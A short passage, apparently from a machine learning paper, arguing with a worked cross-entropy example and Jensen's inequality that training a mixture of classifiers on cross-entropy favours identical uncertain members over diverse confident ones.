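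Training a mixture on cross-entropy does not reliably produce the useful kind of randomness either. A mixture can reach an error of 1/2 in the triangle with members that each commit to one label at every midpoint but disagree with one another. If the members give their chosen label probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average cross-entropy at a midpoint is 2.31. If every member outputs 1/2 instead, it falls to 0.693. By Jensen's inequality, replacing all members by their average never raises the cross-entropy, so if the learner can represent that average, keeping the members different does not lower the loss.
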